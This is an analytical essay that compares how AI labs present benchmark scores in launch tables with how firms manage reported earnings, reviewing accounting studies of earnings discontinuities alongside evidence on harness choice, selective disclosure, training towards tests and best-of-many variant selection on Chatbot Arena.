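# Do AI labs manage reported benchmark scores the way firms manage earnings?

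## What earnings management is and how a model launch resembles it

Earnings management is the use of accounting choices or business decisions to move a company's reported profit towards a target, such as zero, last year's figure, or analysts' forecasts. Accounting researchers took an interest partly because firms report small profits more often than small losses, and narrowly beat forecasts more often than they narrowly miss them. Researchers still disagree about how much of this pattern comes from manipulation.

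AI labs publish benchmark scores under similar pressure. When a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it usually publishes the model's scores on a set of standard tests, often beside competitors' scores. A lab whose model is half a point behind has a reason to look for ways to close the gap. It is an open question whether labs manage scores the way firms manage earnings, and whether this would be visible in the published scores.

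### How a firm finds two cents

Earnings are a firm's profit over a period, usually a quarter or a year. Listed companies also report earnings per share, which is profit divided by the number of shares. A firm can record profit at a different time from when cash changes hands. If it delivers a machine in December and the customer pays in February, the accounts show the sale in December. Profit recorded before or after the cash moves is called an accrual. Accruals usually make earnings a better guide to the health of a business than its bank balance, but many depend on managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay.

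Analysts at banks and research firms forecast each company's earnings per share. Investors treat the average forecast, called the consensus, as the number to beat. A threshold is a number that a firm or lab wants its reported result to reach or beat.

An invented firm has 100 million shares, and analysts expect it to earn $1.90 a share. Shortly before the quarter closes, the finance staff see that it is heading for $1.88, which leaves a gap of $2 million, ignoring tax. The firm had assumed that customers would fail to pay $10 million of what they owe. It now lowers that estimate to $8 million, which raises profit by $2 million without moving any cash. If the customers default after all, the firm records the loss in a later quarter. The firm could instead change its real activities, for example by delaying $2 million of research until the next quarter, in which case the cash would stay in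 the bank and the research would be late. Or it could have lowered analysts' expectations by hinting some weeks earlier that $1.87 was more realistic.

Executives are fairly open about some forms of earnings management. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more, asking only about legal choices. About 80% of those surveyed said they would cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance to meet an earnings target. The survey also described a worthwhile project, which would return 16% to a firm whose capital costs 12%. On average, respondents gave an 80% chance of going ahead if the project would leave earnings exactly at the consensus forecast, and 59% if it would make the firm miss a forecast it would otherwise have matched.

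Few of the executives admitted to accounting manoeuvres. Most of the survey took place in November 2003, soon after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, so some may have been unwilling to admit to them in writing. One interviewee gave a different reason, which was that auditors can question an accounting policy but can hardly challenge a decision to spend less.

Missing an earnings target by a cent or two hurts a firm out of proportion to the size of the miss. Investors believe that most firms can find an extra cent or two, so a firm that misses appears to have used up its slack. One finance chief told Graham and colleagues that "if you see one cockroach, you immediately assume that there are hundreds". We should therefore expect firms to manage earnings specifically to reach the target, and not just to raise profits in general.

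### Benchmarks, and what a score depends on

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, one of the few benchmarks that many labs use, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its creators wrote the questions to be too hard for non-experts, even with a search engine. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

That percentage depends partly on the harness, which is the software, prompts and tools through which a model takes the benchmark. The harness for a multiple-choice test may be little more than a line of instructions, but on a programming test it determines whether the model can search files, run code and try again after an error. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, reports in its post *Why benchmarking is hard* that switching the harness changed GPT-5's result on one coding benchmark by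 up to 11%, and that of another model, Kimi K2 Thinking, by up to 15%.

The gap can be far larger. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar environments, with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an especially capable one. Both figures are true, and both were measured by the organisation behind the benchmark.

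The effort setting controls how much computation a model can use on each question. A higher setting usually raises the score, but answers take longer and cost more. At different times, OpenAI published scores of 5.5% and 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on the same in-house cybersecurity test. According to Forlini, OpenAI said the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

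A launch table lists such scores for a new model, usually beside rivals' scores. The table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, has columns for Astra, Sol, three Anthropic models and one Google model. Many cells hold only a dash, and a note below the table reads "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". The margin is the lab's reported score minus the threshold, in percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, Astra scored 96.0% and the best listed rival 95.3%, a margin of 0.7 points. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, the margin was 0.3 points.

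Those two rows resemble a firm beating its forecast by a cent, but the same table shows Astra trailing the best listed rival by less than a point on two other coding measures, and by 7.8 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions. A narrow win is easy to find in a table this long. A shortage of narrow losses across many tables would be more informative.

### How much of a score is luck

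Suppose the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond are a random draw from a large pool of similar questions. A model that could answer a share *p* of the whole pool will do a little better or worse than *p* on any particular draw. The typical size of that error, the standard error, for a test of *n* questions is

√( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For a model at 85%, this gives √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198) ≈ 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. Roughly two draws in three would fall within 2.5 points of the model's true level, and 19 in 20 within 5 points. The error shrinks as scores approach 100%, to about 1.4 points at 96%. That is still twice Astra's lead on this benchmark, which amounts to between one and two questions.

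When two models are compared, a small lead is slightly stronger evidence of a real difference than the formula implies, because both answer the same questions and tend to miss the same hard ones, which cancels part of the luck. Running the test several times and averaging reduces the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck in which questions are on the test. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with one open model on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread too small to be statistically significant on 198 questions.

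Longer benchmarks have less of this problem, though a narrow lead on one may still mean little. MMLU, an older test, has about 16,000 questions, so the standard error is about 0.3 points for a score in the high eighties. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan argued that Claude 3 Opus's lead over GPT-4 on MMLU, 86.8% to 86.4%, probably didn't mean much, because scores track real-world performance too loosely for a difference of under a point to matter.

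### Why a lab would care about half a point

A narrow lead is weak evidence about a model, but it still determines which model ranks first. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) write in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that launch posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where the field learns what the best models can do. Forlini writes that topping the rankings can help a company win customers and hire engineers and researchers, and that OpenAI would like to be seen as having the best models ahead of a possible stock-market listing in 2027. Anthropic is further along toward a listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26.

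All this makes a motive plausible, but it doesn't establish how strong the motive is at the threshold. Graham and colleagues could ask finance chiefs what happens when a firm misses its earnings target by one cent, while we can only guess how much it hurts a lab to trail by 0.3 points on one benchmark.

### Where the comparison holds and where it is weak

| | Company earnings | Model launch |
|---|---|---|
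| Reporter | A listed firm | The lab that built the model |
| Number | Earnings per share | The reported score |
| Threshold | Zero profit, last year's figure or the analysts' forecast | A rival model's score |
| Audience | Investors, analysts, lenders, customers | Customers, engineers, investors, journalists |
| Means | Accruals, cuts to real spending, guiding forecasts down | Harness and effort settings, training, choice of what to publish |
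| Penalty for a narrow miss | A lower share price and suspicion of hidden trouble | No claim to be best on that benchmark; further cost unknown |

In score management, the counterpart of earnings management, a lab makes choices about training, measurement or publication in order to reach a threshold. The methods are fairly similar. Picking a more favourable harness resembles changing an accounting estimate, since it changes the reported score without changing the model. Training towards the test resembles cutting research to raise profit, since it changes the model itself to do better on a particular benchmark, possibly making it worse in other ways. Target management, where a lab picks a weaker rival or an older score to compare against, resembles persuading analysts to lower their forecasts.

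The comparison is much weaker on timing. A listed firm must report every quarter, even when results are poor. A lab has no fixed reporting dates, so it can hold a model back until its scores compare favourably.

A lab also has no auditor. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), an analysis of the public record of AI test results, covers 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark. For 98.2% of them, only one party, sometimes an outside tester, has reported a score, so there is no second figure to check it against. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that outside organisations check every benchmark score in a model release, as they already do for some safety evaluations.

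Labs also have no single agreed metric. Everybody watches a firm's earnings per share, and the firm can't leave it out of its results. Baack and colleagues counted 231 benchmarks across 139 model releases in 2025, and 63.2% of the benchmarks appeared in only one lab's announcements. Labs therefore have a lot of room for selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable results and omitting unfavourable ones. This also weakens the case for expecting scores to cluster just above the threshold, because a lab that is half a point short can leave out that benchmark and lead with another, while a firm that is a cent short has to raise its reported earnings or report the miss.

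The largest difference may be the threshold. Analysts' forecasts come from people outside the firm, even if the firm influences them. A lab's threshold is a competitor's score, which the competitor may also have managed, perhaps with a different harness or effort setting. The threshold can also rise suddenly on the day a rival launches a new model. Sometimes the lab measures the threshold itself, whereas a firm doesn't calculate the forecast it will be judged against. For HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI ran Anthropic's models and put the results in its own table. A lab may have a good reason to do this, since running every model under one procedure makes the scores easier to compare.

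### Three questions that are easy to run together

If labs manage scores to edge past rivals, the distribution of their published margins over those rivals should have a discontinuity at zero, with too few margins slightly below and too many slightly above. Accounting researchers have run this sort of test on earnings many times, but nobody appears to have published one on AI labs' margins.

Whether scores are inflated is a separate question, and answering it requires an independent score, measured by someone other than the lab for the same model and benchmark. The evidence is mixed. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research fellowship SPAR, compared 194 pairs of lab-reported and independent scores and found that the labs' scores were 5.0 points higher on average. Epoch AI compared labs' GPQA scores with its own and found no significant difference for any of the top models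 it tested, but GPQA has so few questions that an inflation of two or three points in a single model could easily go unnoticed.

Whether scores are inflated and whether margins cluster just above zero are separate questions. If every lab's scores were five points too high, the rivals' scores in the table would be too high as well, and the margins might show no jump at zero. Margins could also cluster above zero when every published score is accurate, because labs left out the benchmarks on which they narrowly lost.

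Scores can look managed even when a lab did not set out to reach a threshold. A lab knows its own model better than an outside tester does and may get a higher score just by running it properly. It may also launch a model when it is ready, which is often about when it overtakes the competition. Showing intent requires other evidence, such as internal messages, a survey like the one of finance chiefs, or an admission like that of Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, that the company had "fudged" its Llama 4 results.

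## What accounting research found at earnings thresholds

Burgstahler and Dichev (1997), in *Earnings management to avoid earnings decreases and losses*, found a jump in the number of firms at the point where losses turn into profits. Small losses were unusually rare and small profits unusually common. They found the same pattern in changes from the previous year's earnings, with unusually few small falls and unusually many small rises. If firms never adjusted their earnings to reach a target, the number of firms at each level of profit should change fairly smoothly near zero. There might still be more small profits than small losses, since most firms make money, but the number should not jump exactly at zero.

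Burgstahler and Dichev concluded that firms manage their earnings to avoid reporting losses and declines. They found signs that firms do this partly through operating cash flow and partly through working capital, the money tied up in things like inventory and unpaid invoices. They offered two possible explanations. Lenders, suppliers and other outsiders may save effort by checking only whether a firm made a profit. People may also judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, as prospect theory holds.

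Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003), in *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, repeated the exercise on 47,847 firm-years (one firm's results for one year) from 1988 to 2000. They divided each firm's net income by its stock-market value at the start of the year, to put large and small firms on the same scale, and sorted the results into bins half a percentage point wide. For a firm worth $1 billion, the bin just above zero covers profits of up to $5 million. That bin held 845 firm-years and the bin just below zero held 368, a ratio of 2.3 to 1.

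A few firms may be enough to produce a discontinuity this conspicuous. Dechow and colleagues drew a trend through the neighbouring bins and estimated that 85% to 90% of the 1,646 firm-years in the two bins above zero would have landed there anyway. Managers may have pushed the other 165 to 247 above zero, which is at most about half a percent of the whole sample. So most firms with a small profit probably didn't manage their earnings to get it, and the chart doesn't show which firms did.

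### Why a target produces a gap

Degeorge, Patel and Zeckhauser (1999), in *Earnings Management to Exceed Thresholds*, modeled the choice an executive faces. The executive's pay rises steadily with reported earnings and includes a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold. The bonus may be an actual payment, or it may represent keeping the job. The executive can add an amount *M* to this year's earnings by borrowing from next year's, which then fall by more than *M*. Each extra dollar borrowed reduces next year's earnings by more than the last, because executives use the least costly methods first.

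In their worked example, the bonus is worth 10 units, each unit of earnings is worth 1, and borrowing *M* costs e^*M* − 1 next year. An executive who is 1 unit short gives up about 1.7 units next year to gain 1 now. That is a net loss of 0.7, which a bonus of 10 easily covers. At 2 units short the net loss is 4.4, and borrowing still pays. At 3 units short it is about 16, and borrowing no longer makes sense. (These sums leave out next year's bonus, which borrowing puts at some risk.)

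So the executive closes the gap only when it is small. An executive who is far short benefits from reporting an even worse year, for example by bringing costs forward, because that makes next year's target easier to reach. An executive slightly over the threshold also holds some earnings back for next year. Reported results cluster at the threshold, with unusually few just below it.

Real executives don't know exactly what earnings will be. When Degeorge and colleagues added this uncertainty to the model, some executives narrowly missed the threshold by accident, so the range just below it was no longer empty. Others aimed a little high to be safe, which moved the peak slightly above the threshold.

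An earnings threshold can influence executives even if only some company boards care about it. Suppose only a quarter of boards do, and each of those has a 40% chance of firing an executive who misses it. An executive who doesn't know which kind of board is in charge then faces a 10% chance of being fired for a miss, which may be enough to prompt some borrowing from future earnings.

Degeorge and colleagues then examined quarterly earnings from 5,387 firms between 1974 and 1996, grouped into bins of one cent per share. They found discontinuities at three thresholds: making a profit, matching earnings from the same quarter of the previous year, and matching the analysts' consensus forecast. Their test statistic compares the number of results at the threshold with the number predicted from neighbouring bins, and a value above 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. It was 6.6 for matching the previous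 year's earnings, 5.6 for matching the forecast and 4.4 for a profit of one cent.

They also tested which threshold took priority. The discontinuity at a one-cent profit appeared whether or not firms had met the other two thresholds. The discontinuity at last year's earnings appeared only among profitable firms, and the one at the forecast appeared only among firms that had met both of the other thresholds.

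There was some sign that firms borrow earnings from later years to reach a threshold, since those that just reached it did worse afterwards. Firms that had missed the previous year's earnings by 1 to 5 cents a share raised their earnings by a median of 13 cents in the following year, compared with 8 cents for firms that had matched the previous year's figure or beaten it by up to 4 cents. A general tendency for good years to follow bad ones probably doesn't explain the difference, because away from the threshold there was almost no relationship between one year's change and the next. This is better evidence of borrowing than the charts alone, although the comparison covers only firms whose final quarter had held up against the year before.

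### Whether the measurement created the jump

Durtschi and Easton (2005, 2009) blamed the discontinuity on how researchers handle their data. They pointed to scaling, the choice of firms in the sample, and differences between profitable and loss-making firms. Burgstahler and Chuk set out to rebut them in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?* (2015).

Scaling means dividing earnings by a measure of firm size, such as market value. If investors pay less for firms they expect to lose money, a $1 million loss is a larger share of market value than a $1 million profit, so it falls further from zero. The bin for small losses would then look rather empty even if no firm had managed its earnings.

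Rounding causes a separate problem, which Degeorge and colleagues had already noticed. Firms report earnings per share to the nearest cent. When researchers divide changes in those earnings by share price, a change of zero stays at zero, while one-cent changes spread over a range of values. This creates a false pile-up at zero. Degeorge and colleagues thought this probably explained the extreme dip in Burgstahler and Dichev's chart of earnings changes, but they still found the discontinuities in their own charts, which used unscaled cents per share and, for earnings changes and forecasts, left out the firms with the highest and lowest share prices.

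Dechow and colleagues found weaker evidence in annual earnings per share. They counted 804 firm-years in the cent above zero and 682 in the cent below, a ratio of only 1.18. Larger jumps appeared between 39 and 40 cents, between 79 and 80 cents, and between 99 cents and a dollar. Earning 40 cents instead of 39 doesn't avoid a loss, so these jumps must have some other cause, perhaps a preference for round numbers. When they charted total profits in bins of $100,000, the ratio was 1.81, closer to the original result.

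Burgstahler and Chuk replied that bins of a fixed size hide the discontinuity, because a large firm can shift far more profit than a small one. In their data, from 1990 to 2009, the median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of firms and nearly $2 billion in the largest. Half a percent of market value is about $37,500 for the median firm in the smallest quarter and $10 million for the median firm in the largest. If a bin is much wider than the amount a firm can plausibly shift, the few managed results are hard to detect among the many ordinary ones. If it is much narrower, the shortage of results below the threshold is spread over several bins and is hard to see in any one. When they made bin width proportional to firm size, they found a statistically significant discontinuity in the three larger quarters of firms, but the result for the smallest quarter was inconclusive.

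Burgstahler and Chuk's reply on scaling is fairly convincing. Durtschi and Easton had shown that the discontinuity disappears under a different research design, but it would also disappear if their design were worse at detecting it. Burgstahler and Chuk also cite three studies that found discontinuities in earnings measures managers have reason to care about, but not in closely related measures scaled and sampled in the same way. Degiannakis and Jørgensen avoided the argument about bins by using a test that doesn't need them, and found discontinuities in both scaled and unscaled earnings.

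Sample selection looks more plausible as a partial explanation. Stock exchanges used to favour profitable firms, which would keep some small losses out of the data. At the end of 1995 the New York Stock Exchange began to admit loss-making firms that met other conditions. Dechow and colleagues found that the ratio of small profits to small losses among its firms fell afterwards from 2.68 to 1.76. But there was also a smaller discontinuity among firms that had been listed for more than 20 years, which the conditions for joining an exchange can hardly explain.

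### Taxes and write-downs

Taxes can produce a jump at zero in the distribution of after-tax earnings even if no firm aims for it. Suppose firms' pre-tax earnings are spread evenly around zero, and the government taxes profits at 35% but gives no relief for losses. Every pre-tax profit between zero and $1 million becomes an after-tax profit between zero and $650,000. The same number of firms now falls in a range 65% as wide, so small profits are 1/0.65 ≈ 1.54 times as common as losses of the same size. Real tax systems usually give some relief for losses, which makes the effect smaller.

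One-off charges, such as writing down the value of a failed acquisition, can also turn what would have been a small loss into a large one. This adds to the effect by reducing the number of firms in the bin just below zero.

Taxes alone would not produce the ratio of 2.3 in Dechow and colleagues' main chart, but taxes and write-downs together could account for a fair part of it. However, Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the discontinuity does not depend on the effects its critics proposed. Managers also have some say over when to take write-downs, so write-downs can themselves be a way to manage earnings. In the model, an executive whose earnings are too far below the threshold to reach it would want to take them all at once.

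### The missing accruals

If managers turn small losses into small profits through accounting estimates, their firms' accruals should look unusual. To test this, Dechow and colleagues used a statistical model to predict each firm's normal accruals from its sales growth, its property and equipment, and its accruals the year before. Researchers call the unpredicted portion discretionary accruals and treat it as a rough measure of manipulation.

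Discretionary accruals averaged 2.2% of assets among firms with small profits and 1.7% among firms with small losses, a difference that was not statistically significant. Other firms averaged about zero. Discretionary accruals were positive for 61% of firms in the bin just above zero earnings and 63% in the bin just below. The high accruals among firms with small profits would fit earnings management on their own, but firms with small losses had similar accruals.

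Dechow and colleagues also removed every firm with positive discretionary accruals from the chart. If those firms had turned losses into profits by inflating their accruals, the discontinuity should have shrunk. Instead, the ratio of small profits to small losses rose from 2.30 to 2.45.

The accrual model may be too crude. Even the best version explained only about 20% of the variation in accruals, though it tended to give high values to firms that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had accused of inflating their earnings. Alternatively, accruals may not be the main cause of the discontinuity. Dechow and colleagues left both possibilities open and suggested a third, that firms with small losses may have tried to reach a profit and failed because their auditors rejected the last adjustment.

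An apparently better test subtracts discretionary accruals from each firm's earnings to see whether the discontinuity disappears. It does, but Dechow and colleagues found that subtracting random numbers with the same spread also removes it. Adding noise to any distribution smooths its sharp edges. Degiannakis and Jørgensen found no discontinuity in earnings without the discretionary part and took this as support for earnings management, but their result seems open to the same objection.

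Managers may also use methods that don't show up in accruals. In *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, Roychowdhury found unusual patterns in the real activities of firms with small profits. His further tests suggested these were attempts to avoid a loss more than sensible responses to business conditions. This fits what finance chiefs told Graham and colleagues about cutting spending to meet a target.

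But a change in real activity isn't necessarily bad. A profit is a clear goal, and Dechow and colleagues point out that staff may work harder when the firm is close to it. That would produce a discontinuity even though every reported profit is real and nobody has misled anyone.

### How the jump faded

In 2002, after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act set up a board to oversee auditors, made chief executives and chief financial officers vouch personally for the accounts, and required firms to report on their internal controls. Gilliam and colleagues found a discontinuity in annual earnings in every year but one from 1976 to 2002, and in no year from 2003 to 2012.

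The discontinuity's disappearance counts against the idea that it was only an artefact. Researchers went on scaling their data after 2002, and Gilliam and colleagues found that the alternative explanations were not needed to account for either the discontinuity or its disappearance. If new rules made it disappear, the discontinuity was probably due at least partly to behaviour that those rules discouraged.

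It is less clear whether the Act was responsible. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, noticed that many internet firms with almost no sales had gone public in the late 1990s. These firms were bound to lose money, but their losses were tiny relative to their high market values. They therefore filled the bin just below zero, and the discontinuity shrank without any other firm changing its behaviour.

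Chardonnens and colleagues removed firms with sales below $2 million and compared the number of small losses each year with the number expected from a smooth curve. The table gives some of their results for two bin widths, which are expressed as shares of market value. A figure of −68% means about two-thirds of the expected small losses were missing.

| Year | Losses of up to 0.5% | Losses of up to 1.5% |
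|---|---|---|
| 1991 | −68% | −47% |
| 1997 | −39% | −33% |
| 2000 | −7% | −15% |
| 2002 | −41% | −23% |
| 2003 | −19% | +1% |
| 2010 | −41% | −8% |
| 2015 | −36% | −15% |
| 2019 | +29% | −5% |

The discontinuity seems to vanish in 2003, right after the Act, when measured with the wider bin, but with the narrower one it fades unevenly from the 1990s and is back in 2010. Chardonnens and colleagues concluded that there was no sharp break in 2002, and suggested that investors' gradual loss of interest in profits may have played an important part.

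The evidence from quarterly earnings doesn't establish a single cause either. Kerstein and Rai (2018), in *Reexamination of earnings management before and after SOX*, found that the quarterly discontinuity had already fallen significantly in 2000, after SEC staff issued new accounting guidance in late 1999, and found only mixed evidence that the Act reduced it further. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* (2025), which covers about 830,000 quarterly results, reports that a smaller discontinuity remained until 2013 and then largely disappeared. One proposed explanation is that the Act affected quarterly accounts less because US firms need an audit only for their annual ones. This may explain why the quarterly discontinuity lasted longer, but not why it faded after 2013, when quarterly accounts still didn't need an audit.

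In 2006, the European Union introduced audit rules broadly similar to those in the US, and it tightened them in 2014. Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024), in *Kinked accounting?*, found that the European discontinuity stayed about the same throughout. The US law is stricter about internal controls and executives' personal responsibility, so those provisions could still explain why the US result was different. European firms may also have stronger reasons to avoid reporting a loss.

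### When the forecast moves towards the firm

The discontinuity at analysts' forecasts grew while the one at zero profit faded. Dechow and colleagues found that in 1989, 1.21 firms beat the forecast by one or two cents for every firm that missed it by as much. By 2001 the ratio was 1.98. Over roughly the same period, the ratio of small profits to small losses fell from 2.09 to 1.31. Degeorge and colleagues had found the forecast to be the weakest of the three thresholds, but it seemed to be becoming the most important.

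Firms had good reason to care about meeting analysts' forecasts. *The Rewards to Meeting or Beating Earnings Expectations* reports that investors rewarded firms for doing so, even after accounting for their overall performance that quarter. The pattern in how often firms beat forecasts suggested that they were managing both their earnings and analysts' expectations.

A threshold of zero is fixed, but managers can try to lower analysts' forecasts. Degeorge and colleagues retell a story from *Fortune* magazine about a meeting at which Bill Gates and Microsoft's finance chief gave analysts a particularly bleak account of the company's future, then congratulated each other on having lowered expectations. Richardson (2001) noted that nearly all the early research had found analysts too optimistic. Researchers began to document systematic pessimism about quarterly earnings only around the turn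 of the century.

Analysts may also lower their forecasts unprompted, to stay on good terms with the firms they cover. *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?* (Barth, Landsman and colleagues, 2024) found that analysts tend to change their earnings forecast by too little in reports that also change the target share price and the recommendation. An analyst with good news can pass it on through the target price and the recommendation, while leaving the earnings forecast low enough for the firm to beat.

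This bias is predictable, so Barth and colleagues could estimate it and take it out of the forecasts. Before the correction there were 2.43 small beats for every small miss, and afterwards there were 1.49. If an even balance would be a ratio of 1, the correction removes

(2.43 − 1.49) / (2.43 − 1) ≈ 0.66

or about 66% of the asymmetry. They also found that firms whose analysts did more of this relied less on discretionary accruals to reach the forecast. It seems that a firm with an easy target has less need to adjust its earnings.

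An even balance is only a convenient baseline, and the remaining third isn't necessarily earnings management. Still, researchers had for years used narrow beats as a sign that a firm had managed its earnings, and on these figures much of the pattern reflected analysts' behaviour.

Heater, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Winning is not enough*, found that the market has reacted increasingly negatively to firms that just meet or just beat the forecast. Firms have shifted towards beating it by larger margins, although the share that meets or beats it has stayed about the same. In the 1990s, the average firm fell short of the forecast by one or two cents, and its shares rose by 0.30% around the announcement. In the 2010s, the average firm beat the forecast by one or two cents, and its shares fell by 0.30%.

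Investors now appear to expect firms to beat their published earnings forecasts. Heater and colleagues predicted each firm's earnings surprise from its past surprises and those of similar firms, and found that share prices barely moved when the actual surprise matched the prediction. The threshold that matters is therefore probably a cent or two above the published forecast. The discontinuity at the forecast itself has been disappearing, but firms might still be managing their earnings to reach the higher threshold.

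### Reading a jump in model scores

If AI labs' launch tables contained far more narrow leads than narrow deficits, the cause could be a favourable harness or selective disclosure. Engineers could also have kept improving a model until it passed its rival. In that case the model would really be better, much as a firm's profit is real when its staff worked harder to earn it.

The accrual studies suggest one way to narrow this down. If labs get narrow leads by measuring their own models generously, the gap between reported and independent scores should be larger for models that narrowly lead than for models that narrowly trail. As with accruals, finding no difference would be hard to interpret, because labs might be using a method that the comparison can't detect. It would also help to check for discontinuities at thresholds that labs have no reason to care about, such as the score of an obsolete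 model. Finding one there would suggest that something about the data was producing it.

Benchmark scores have a similar rounding problem. If two models are each run once on GPQA Diamond, their scores can differ only in steps of one question, or about half a point, and some will tie exactly. Dividing each margin by its standard error, to put different benchmarks on one scale, would leave the ties at zero and scatter the one-question leads, just as dividing by share price leaves zeros in place and scatters one-cent amounts. Bin width also matters, because a bin half a point wide holds only one possible margin on GPQA Diamond but about 80 on the much longer MMLU.

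A change in the mix of labs could be misleading, as it was with the internet firms. If several new labs began releasing models that usually trail the leaders slightly, the shortage of narrow deficits would shrink even if the established labs behaved as before. A comparison over time would need to follow the same labs.

The threshold may be the hardest part to identify. Analysts produced about two-thirds of the asymmetry in earnings surprises. Similarly, a narrow lead in a launch table may come from a low score for the rival, even if the lab's own score is accurate. Customers may also learn to ignore leads of half a point, as investors learned to ignore earnings that beat forecasts by a cent. Labs would then have reason to aim for a lead of two or three points, and a smooth distribution of leads around zero would not show that they had stopped managing their scores.

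## How a lab can move a reported score without inventing it

A lab can raise a reported score in at least five ways before it publishes a launch table. It can train the model towards the test, pick whichever of several variants scores best, repeat the test and report the best run, choose a favourable harness and effort setting, or test a version of the model that customers can't get. In each case the lab did measure the score it reports. Several of these practices are also ordinary engineering, so the score alone rarely shows whether a lab has done anything wrong.

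### Training towards the test

The crudest way to raise a score is to train a model on the test questions, so that it can memorise the answers. A subtler way is to train it on similar questions. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports a common suspicion about SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software: that developers choose training examples that closely resemble the test's, with an effect much like memorisation.

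*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on examples similar to a test's can raise a model's score. It studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. The researchers kept the amount of training fixed and varied the share of examples that came from the site. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% with no examples from the site to 49.9% when they made up 70% of the training data. The model improved little on other tasks.

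LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the retrained model. That is a fair objection for Chatbot Arena. But most benchmarks in a launch table are fixed, automated tests like ArenaHard, and for those the experiment is a reasonable guide to what is possible. A leading lab's model has probably already seen plenty of similar material, so it would gain less.

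The main drawback for a lab of training on examples that resemble the test is that, on a fixed training budget, they replace examples that might have taught the model something else. The lab also gives up more as it targets more benchmarks. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats a leaderboard as an election in which the datasets are voters and the models are candidates, and examines how many datasets a developer must train on to put a chosen model first. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the smallest set. This offers limited protection, because a lab needs only a set that fits its training budget. A lab that trails by half a point on one benchmark needs to target only that benchmark.

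Outsiders can rarely see whether a lab has trained a model to do well on a particular benchmark. The leading labs keep most of their training data secret, and an independent tester who reruns the benchmark will get the same high score, because the change is in the model. A better check is to write new questions of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them.

### Choosing among model variants

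At the end of development, a lab usually has several candidate versions of a model, each slightly better at different things. It may choose to release the one that scores highest on a prominent benchmark.

Chatbot Arena let companies test unreleased models under code names without requiring them to publish the results. Singh and colleagues sampled votes from January to March 2025 and identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Another 16 variants on the site's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. They had submitted the sample's four private Cohere variants as an experiment.

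The gain from picking the best of several scores is easiest to work out when the models are identical. Suppose a lab submits *k* copies of one model under different names. Their scores differ only by luck, and reporting the highest gives an

expected gain = *m*(*k*) × *s*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the copies' scores, a measure of how widely luck spreads them. The multiplier *m*(*k*) is the expected maximum of *k* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for two copies, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27. The first few copies therefore bring most of the gain.

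Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of selection and reported a gain of about 100 rating points from ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in their detailed account. By the formula, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 to produce the second. The simulated gain depends almost entirely on the assumed spread, which LMArena complained the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena itself estimated that 50 tests and 3,000 votes would produce a gain of about 11 points, which would fade as new votes came in.

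Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, used actual votes to estimate the gain. In a sample of 4,676 Arena match-ups, with a median of only 163 per model, reporting the best of 27 entries would add about 45 points through luck alone. But the typical new model has 3,464 votes at launch, which reduces the gain to about 10 points. This implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, as does LMArena's estimate. The gain from luck was therefore probably much closer to 10 points than to 100. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with a 10-point lead wins about 51.4% of votes against the other model, which matters little to a user but may move the model up a place.

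Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the two scores' margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but a lab that can see both scores before publishing can still choose the 1069.

They then submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Luck is a less likely explanation for a gap of 38 points, although these margins of error overlap slightly too. Voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version. If so, the test helped to find a better model, at least by the voters' standards, and LMArena argued that a good benchmark should do this.

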